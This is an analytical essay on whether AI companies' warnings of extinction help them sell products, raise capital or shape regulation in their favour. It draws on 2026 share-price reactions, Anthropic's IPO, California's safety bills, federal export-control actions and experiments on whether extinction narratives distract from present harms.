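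Within about three weeks, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, could also complete the simulated attack. This made Anthropic's caution less useful, but also made it harder to dismiss the danger as one company's invention.

In mid-April Bloomberg reported that some investors had offered Anthropic funding at a valuation of $800 billion or more, over twice the $380 billion of its February funding round. But the day before it announced Mythos, Anthropic had said that its sales were running at more than $30 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Growth that fast would probably have brought higher offers even without warnings of catastrophe.

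The model might also have affected other companies' share prices without the alarm. Shares in several cybersecurity firms fell in late March when Fortune reported a leaked draft of the Mythos announcement. But cybersecurity shares had also fallen in February, when Anthropic released an ordinary security tool without any talk of catastrophe, so investors seem to have responded to what the software could do.

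### The warnings of September 2026

The September warnings are a better test, because this time the speakers talked about human extinction and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Jacob Coxon's resignation post got more attention in a few days than any ordinary advertising campaign gets, but its message was a strange one for a company to advertise. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon had also given up shares to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

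Amodei's essay followed on Saturday 12 September. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had backed him by Monday. They included Altman, who five months earlier had accused Anthropic of marketing by fear. Their support made the warning more newsworthy but less useful for setting Anthropic apart from its competitors.

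#### What investors did on 14 September

Shares in AI hardware companies fell on the Monday, the first trading day after the essay. Nvidia closed 3.3 percent lower, AMD 4 percent, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

The Nasdaq Composite, the broadest index of an American exchange with many technology companies, closed at 26,186.41, down 0.56 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) and *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), from Austria's trend.at, both give that figure. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) put the Nasdaq's fall at 1 percent, probably from earlier in the day, because *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) describes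 sharp early falls and then a recovery. The News International gave 0.5 percent for a fund that tracks a Nasdaq index.

The heads of the industry issued their gravest warning so far, and AI shares fell that Monday. Defenders of the companies could use this as a simple reply to Serazio and Seymour, but the shares that fell most belonged to companies that sell chips, not companies that sell AI. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by late morning Alphabet had risen almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. The communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, was up 2.79 percent at the close.

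Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress in AI slows, Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres and still collect income from those they already have, which leaves them with more cash. Nvidia would lose revenue because it depends on their spending on data centres.

If Luria is right, investors were reacting to the proposal to slow down rather than the claim that AI might kill people. A claim that AI is very powerful should raise share prices, while a slowdown should lower them. Amodei's essay contained both messages, so we can't tell from one day's prices how investors reacted to each.

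Luria also doubted that any slowdown would happen, because the labs had not said they would stop training models. President Trump was calling the danger a hoax, which made enforced limits look unlikely. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, expected that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others would use the time to catch up.

Investors had other worries that day. Oil had passed $108 a barrel in the morning before falling back, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday. On Tuesday the Nasdaq Composite fell again, by 0.84 percent, more than on the day of the warnings. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) blamed interest rates for that fall. Monday's small drop in the index is therefore weak evidence of the warnings' effect. The split between chip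 makers and their customers is better evidence, because higher interest rates don't explain why Nvidia fell while Alphabet rose.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September, so we have no share prices for the two companies that might have gained most. The share prices of their large investors are a poor substitute. Alphabet and Amazon both own big stakes in Anthropic, but that morning Alphabet rose while Amazon fell 1.6 percent.

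### What happened to Anthropic's share offering

On 18 November Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company had increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and raised $81 billion. Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. The offering raised more than SpaceX's in June, which had been the largest until then.

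Anthropic's shares briefly passed $111 on 19 November, their first day of trading. They closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, even though the main American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they fell below the $83 offer price for the first time, which one analyst called "the real price discovery" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Around 27 November, a German market report, *Erfolgreiche erste Börsenwoche* (2026), described the shares as rising strongly and trading above the offer price.

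The offering shows that two months of talk about extinction had not frightened investors away, but it doesn't show whether the talk attracted any. Buyers had a more ordinary reason to be interested, because Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier (Oreskovic (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Will Hobbs, an investment manager who thought the shares too expensive, told Krudy he was concerned about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could hold off competitors, and did not mention extinction as a reason to buy or to stay away.

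Anthropic's offering valued it at a quarter less than the $2 trillion people had talked of in September, so it would be just as easy to argue that the warnings cost the company money. But the difference could also be due to the scandal that forced out Nvidia's chief executive the week before the offering, the recent election of a Congress hostile to data centres, or investors' worries about the industry's debts.

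Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). This is weak evidence that the company uses such warnings as advertising, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks and shareholders can sue over those they leave out. But it does show that Anthropic's message to investors was consistent with its public one.

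### Do companies warn when they need money?

Amodei's September essay came two months before the largest share sale in history, which fits the second prediction well. But Anthropic raises money so often that almost any essay by its chief executive would appear close to a funding round. It announced large rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. Amodei published a warning in January 2026, a few weeks before the last of these, but he also published a hopeful essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", in October 2024, six weeks before Amazon put another $4 billion into the company. Judged by timing alone, hopeful essays help AI companies raise money as much as warnings do.

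In November, after Anthropic's share offering, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which again called for AI development to slow down and proposed principles for a law. If his warnings were mainly a way to sell the shares, he had less need of them by then. However, Anthropic still benefits from a high share price and will probably need more money.

OpenAI fits the prediction less well, because Altman backed the call to slow down while postponing a share sale. Companies can also raise money without warning of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has spent years mocking predictions of extinction, raised about $1 billion for his new company, AMI Labs, in March 2026.

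In their paid advertising, AI companies promote everyday usefulness rather than warn of catastrophe. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for people starting businesses. The ones he describes offer to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. He thinks the commercials make the technology seem acceptable while the warnings make it seem powerful. But marketing departments test what persuades customers, and apparently none has found that warnings of extinction do. This is weaker evidence about investors, who don't choose shares based on television commercials.

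In the second essay, Amodei acknowledges that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that these sometimes attract customers too. This could be worth a great deal, since there are few top AI researchers. But a company can earn a reputation for being careful without warning of catastrophe, by publishing its safety tests and refusing risky business. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its principles, though a critic could fairly ask how much.

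### Why not hide the danger?

Companies with dangerous products have usually denied the danger. In 1954 American tobacco firms advertised in hundreds of newspapers that they did not believe cigarettes were harmful. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, yet the company publicly cast doubt on such forecasts. This suggests that these firms did not expect warnings about their products to help sell them.

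Under Newport's post, one reader mentioned the oil companies' secrecy, and another replied that AI companies might be pursuing the same goal, a higher share price, by publicizing the danger instead. The second reader has a point. A warning of extinction loses an AI company fewer sales than the truth about cancer would have lost a tobacco company. A smoker who believes the warning can escape most of the harm by quitting, but someone who cancels a Claude subscription faces the same risk of extinction and loses a useful assistant.

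The comparison with tobacco is still partly useful, because admitting a danger can hurt a company in ways other than lost sales. A company that says publicly that its product might kill everyone gives regulators a reason to restrict it and lawyers a statement to quote in court, both of which tobacco firms feared. Any investment the warning attracts has to outweigh those risks for the company to benefit.

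### What evidence would settle it

The effect on sales to businesses would be the easiest to test. Researchers could show several hundred managers who buy software the same description of an AI model's abilities, add a warning of catastrophe for half of them at random, and ask each how much they would pay. The results would support Serazio's claim if the managers who read the warning offered more, but not if they offered less because they worried about a machine that disobeys.

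Investors' reasons are harder to observe, because people rarely admit that a frightening essay made them buy. Private documents, such as Scott's email, are better evidence. The memos in which investment funds justified buying Anthropic shares would show whether the funds saw its warnings as a sign of power, a sign of good management or a legal risk. Such documents usually become public only through lawsuits, often years later.

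Since 19 November researchers have also been able to test this with Anthropic's share price. Before looking at the prices, they would need to list the company's warnings, starting with Amodei's November essay. They would then compare its shares with those of similar companies in the hours after each warning, keeping claims about what AI can do separate from calls to slow down. They would also need many warnings. If the shares move about 4 percent on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, an average over 64 warnings would still be uncertain by about half a percentage point (4 divided by the square root of 64), so a typical gain of 1 percent would only just be detectable.

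## Do warnings win rules that favour the leading companies?

A warning that brings an AI company no customers could still benefit it by leading to a law that hurts its rivals more. This is one kind of regulatory capture. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the rules that govern them and benefit from them. Companies can also capture the process by persuading officials to pass weak rules or none at all. Critics accuse AI companies of both, but a company that wants rules to hold back rivals should lobby for strict ones, while a company that wants to be left alone should lobby against them.

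### How a safety rule could protect a large company

The simplest way for a rule to favour the leading companies is to impose costs that do not depend on a company's size. For example, a law could make every AI developer spend $5 million a year on outside tests, audits and lawyers.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost of complying | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 million | 0.01% |
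| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $50 million | $5 million | 10% |

The cost of complying with a rule might wipe out the smallest company's profit, while the largest would barely notice it. Legislators can spare small companies by exempting those with revenue below, say, $500 million, but a company that grew past that line would still pay 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a similar point about proposals from OpenAI, describing audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to join the leaders.

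A $5 million audit adds little to the cost of joining the leading companies, because training one of the most capable models costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Some economists think this expense could make AI a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. But if a few companies do end up controlling AI, the cost of training is a more likely cause than the audit.

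Licences can protect a company more directly. If companies need government approval to sell a powerful model, every refusal or delay helps those that already have it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic copies never reach the market.

Limits on open models would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competition. Anyone can download an open model and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw it or see what people do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on computers they control. They could easily obey a rule requiring developers to monitor users or shut a model down, but the developer of an open model could not.

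An exemption from antitrust law would instead let competitors make agreements that are normally illegal. If the leading companies all agreed to improve their models more slowly, none would fall behind the others and each could spend less on competing, but customers would wait longer for better products.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained why such rules can attract odd allies. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed the legal shops. The Baptists, who never had to meet the bootleggers, gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans.

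Yandle's model also helps predict what a rule will look like, because profiteers care about details that campaigners may overlook. The Sunday laws stopped shops from selling alcohol but did not stop people from drinking it, and a bootlegger would have gained nothing from a law that stopped the drinking. Looking for bootleggers in AI policy therefore requires reading the details of the rules.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". In his version, the Baptists sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open models. He predicted that the bootleggers would win, as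 he thought the big banks had done after the 2008 financial crisis.

Andreessen also counted people who are paid salaries or grants to spread alarm as probable bootleggers. By that standard, almost every professional safety researcher is a bootlegger, and so is Andreessen, who earns his living from start-ups that new rules might burden. The model also fits his own side, because programmers who sincerely believe in open software can oppose the same bill as investors who want no regulation. But his interests were mixed, since his firm had bought shares in OpenAI that spring and would have profited from the cartel he attacked.

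### The accusers and their interests

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. His firm, AI Fund, helps start companies that build products on other firms' models, so it benefits when good models are free. The same month, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its Llama models while OpenAI and Anthropic charged for theirs.

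David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the most influential version of the charge in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology, Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. The next month, the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still had stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI, though he disputed its account of his conflicts of interest. In September 2026 he also asked why a company that wanted to slow down needed anyone's permission.

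Matt Stoller makes the charge from the anti-monopoly left, saying that AI executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the companies have a sustainable business, because they compete fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese open models. Companies in a price war have an obvious reason to welcome limits on competition. Stoller also thinks the companies are probably unprofitable, but Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Stoller has written against monopolies for years and sells subscriptions to a newsletter about them.

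Sacks and Stoller make the same accusation against the companies. In response, Sacks wants fewer AI laws, while Stoller wants elected governments to write tougher ones without the companies' help. Testing the accusation requires looking at which laws the companies supported and which they fought.

### Altman's licence and Europe's AI Act

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and to withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. He said he did not want the rules to hold back start-ups or open-source developers working on less capable systems. Critics have cited this testimony ever since as proof that OpenAI wanted a barrier against its rivals.

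In Europe, however, OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules. In June 2023 *Time* published a paper that the company had sent to European Union officials the previous year, while they were drafting the AI Act. The draft law imposed heavy duties, including testing, documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The version that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat such models as inherently high-risk, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same change, so it cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

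The strongest opposition to the Act that autumn came from smaller companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany won their governments' support for letting developers of general-purpose models write their own codes of conduct, but the final law did not adopt this approach. It applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations and exempts open models below that threshold from some of the paperwork. A start-up's opposition to a law is some evidence that it expects the law to help its larger rivals, but in this case the larger rivals were also trying to weaken the law.

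Altman later abandoned the idea of licences, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous". OpenAI was much larger by then and would have found a licensing agency easier to deal with than in 2023. If he had proposed licences to keep competitors out, he dropped the plan when it had become more useful to him. The proposal may have served him better as a way to look responsible. It placed no burden on OpenAI, since Congress never came close to creating the agency.

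### California's two safety bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, even though it was a chance to get safety rules that could act as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI said Congress should handle the issue instead. Anthropic first declined to support the bill and asked for changes. It later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls this waffling.

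The changes Anthropic had won weakened the bill. Legislators dropped a planned state office for overseeing advanced models and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before harm occurred. A company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would have wanted to keep the office. Anthropic argued at the time, reasonably but also to its own benefit, that officials did not yet know enough about the risks to write detailed rules.

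Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it exempted smaller models, which he thought could be just as dangerous. The exemption would have protected small companies from the law.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for any of the leading companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar European or federal commitments.

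In a 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei cited both bills to answer the charge of regulatory capture. He said that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors, and that SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption is not quite complete, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations escapes the heavier duties but still has to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. Few small companies can afford to train such a model, so his main point still holds. Sacks was right that Anthropic helped to pass state laws, but given their size limits, it is hard to see how those laws damaged many start-ups.

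SB 53 could still help Anthropic against companies of its own size. Its requirements resemble the safety policies Anthropic had already published voluntarily, so Anthropic had less to change than a rival that had published little. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but his main argument is that Amodei consistently asks for rules that would give Anthropic an advantage over the rest of the industry. The advantage from SB 53 was small, because OpenAI and Google had published similar policies.

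### Attempts to stop the states

While Anthropic was supporting state laws, other companies were asking the federal government to block them. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal officials.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Because the ban was in a budget bill, the Senate could pass it with 51 votes instead of the 60 usually needed to end debate, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* and called for a national transparency standard instead. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology moving so fast, and that the ban could leave nobody overseeing it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic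 CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a more detailed bargain to Congress. A new federal law, based on those of California, New York and Illinois, would replace state laws on the same risks. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to test the most capable models before release.

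Khan went through this plan clause by clause and found that it would be weaker than it looked. The government could not stop a company from releasing a model that failed its tests, and the company could also release a model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. There is still no agreed method for measuring some of the dangers, such as loss of control, and OpenAI wanted the government to develop those methods with the companies. If Congress cancelled the state laws before the methods were ready, the companies could spend years with no working rules.

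Khan also criticises the plan's definition of safety. It covers cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself, but leaves out privacy, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Rules about those everyday harms account for most of what regulation costs a company with products to sell. Khan thinks the narrow definition is defensible, because it covers the catastrophic risks, but also convenient for OpenAI. In this case a warning could help to win a favourable rule, because people who fear extinction may accept a law that covers little else.

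This is close to what specialists had expected. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture American regulation. The experts worried mainly that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues officials discuss, and 13 described direct lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, often through funding, and nine mentioned companies' control over information that officials need.

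Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these practices are, and people who work on AI policy may be unusually suspicious of companies. The interviews are most useful as evidence of what informed observers feared. Few of their concerns were about anything like Andreessen's cartel of licensed suppliers.

Lobbying spending gives him little support either. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000. Meta, whose chief AI scientist mocked the warnings, spent about $24 million, though that covered all its lobbying, not only AI.

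### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

Anthropic changed its position on 10 June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its plan. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that Congress should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass independent tests in four areas:

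- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse

A public agency or government-authorised private testers would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The law would include safeguards against political favouritism.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The plan resembles the licence Andreessen had warned about. Its threshold is based on computing power, with no exemption for low-revenue companies, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would need approval too. The plan would probably be hardest on open models. A regulator that finds a fault in Claude can order Anthropic to switch it off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have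 downloaded, so a careful regulator would demand more proof of safety before allowing its release.

However, Amodei told Baker that Anthropic wanted stricter tests for the leading models than for those behind them. Anthropic would be among the first companies to face such tests, and a failure could cost it billions of dollars in sales. A company that wanted only to keep start-ups out could have asked for expensive paperwork without giving officials the power to ban its own best product.

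#### The terms of "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's September essay added slower development to these demands. Europe already required much of the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that developers of the most powerful models there have had to test for serious risks and report incidents since August 2025, yet Amodei never mentions Europe.

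Karpf doubts that the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could stay independent. He expects that they would work beside people earning far more, and that many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. If the company paid them equally well, they would depend on its money. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He adds that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. Amodei calls on governments to require outside evaluators at other AI companies, but until they do, Anthropic can choose its own.

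Some of the essay's terms would hurt foreign rivals. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists limits on selling chips to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese companies that sell cheap alternatives to Claude would find it harder to keep up. Amodei has supported limits on chip sales for years on national security grounds, and they would also serve Anthropic's commercial interest.

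Amodei's antitrust request caused the most suspicion. He asked the government to mediate between competitors or grant them a narrow waiver, so they could discuss safety without breaking the law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the idea "a ruse". Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its head of policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

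On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The consumers do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and under American antitrust law a sincere motive would not necessarily make such an agreement legal.

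The lawsuit partly answers Sacks's question. A company can slow down alone without asking anyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so to some extent. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. But companies that slow down together risk having to pay customers three times any damages. They might also profit, since a joint slowdown would let them spend less on data centres. At least one analyst noted this when chip makers' shares fell after the essay.

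Nobody has shown that the companies made a binding agreement, or that customers paid more because of one. A waiver limited to sharing test results and reports of dangerous behaviour would do little to help them form a cartel, but one that let them jointly decide when to release new models would give them almost everything a cartel needs. Whether Amodei's proposal amounts to capture therefore depends on details that Congress has not written.

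In his November essay, Amodei moved further from the rules that companies trying to form a cartel should want. According to Parekh, he now asks for a government agency that could stop a company from training a model, even before there were plans to sell it. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying the rules should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day that also called for limits on superintelligence, but it did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

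### The government blocks Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls against his company's Claude Mythos 5, which had recently been released, and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the order as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July.

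Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing law or a new one from Congress. Export controls were already law, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

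OpenAI soon had to deal with it too. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that OpenAI did not want this process to become "the long-term default". Conner notes in another Center for American Progress piece, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that OpenAI did not get permission for a wide release until about 8 July. Companies that had counted on Trump to leave them alone were shocked, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry wished for a return to the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured.

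These events make it unlikely that Anthropic controlled the officials it had alarmed. Conner traces the June order to Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could do to computer networks. That warning helped start a process that took the company's two best models off the market for 19 days.

A writer in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that officials were not very frightened of the models and imposed the ban to punish Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration over limits on the military use of Claude. If so, the ban is weak evidence about the effect of warnings. Either way, it did not protect Anthropic from competition.

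The new system could still come to favour large companies. Its rules are secret, and a company with a big office in Washington is more likely than a start-up to learn what officials want. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more that the government could gain control over the companies. If a company can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand favours in return for approval.

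Amodei still supported testing after the ban, telling Baker that he was "very supportive" of what he had heard about the administration's plans to test models before release, though he wanted to see the details. In his November essay, he asks for a defined legal process in place of arbitrary and secret decisions.

### Which kinds of capture the record supports

The best-supported finding is that leading companies worked to weaken or delay rules. OpenAI did so in Brussels, California and Washington, and Anthropic helped to soften SB 1047 before half-heartedly supporting it. The companies seldom used stories of extinction to do this. Instead, they told calmer stories about their technology and warned about foreign competition. OpenAI told European officials that its model was not especially risky, and in 2025 Altman opposed requiring government approval, warning that the United States might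 lose its lead.

The companies have also influenced what the rules cover. Stories of catastrophe probably helped them, because SB 53 and OpenAI's federal plan both focus on rare disasters. Safety campaigners wanted that focus too, and governments have few experts of their own who could have proposed something different.

Andreessen's prediction that warnings would create a protected cartel has little support. By December 2026 Congress had passed no licensing law, and the main state laws placed their heaviest duties on the largest companies. A president who called the danger a hoax introduced the closest thing to a licence, and he first targeted the company that had warned most about the danger. Amodei's plans could still produce a cartel if Congress combined a broad antitrust waiver with tests that only rich companies could afford. Legislators could make that less likely by keeping the waiver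 narrow and charging the largest companies a fee to pay for small companies' tests.

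## Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

The safety laws that AI companies have supported deal mainly with rare disasters. Some critics think stories of extinction have narrowed the wider debate about AI in the same way. They argue that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so a government worried about AI that could kill everyone has less of each for software that gets people wrongly arrested.

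In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training in a letter that cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of the paper's co-authors objected, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that use it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but complained that hype about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their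 research* that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, list neglected harms that include discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has compared the extinction story to a ghost story that hijacks attention, and worries most about the power that a few companies hold. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, builds on Whittaker's work and adds that people may come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. In May 2026 Bender was still arguing that talk of doom is a distraction, telling the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here", according to Tech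 Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

People these critics distrust have also made this argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate problems.

Stories of extinction could distract the public, funders of research and campaigns, or lawmakers. Evidence about one of these groups is of little use for judging the others. Voters might worry about biased software as much as ever while their representatives ignore it.

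### An experiment on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories of extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

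In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

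The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for this. An asterisk marks the effects that remained significant.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
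|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In Study 1, the headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and expected the two to have about the same impact if they happened.

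Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 favours the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But Study 3 included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

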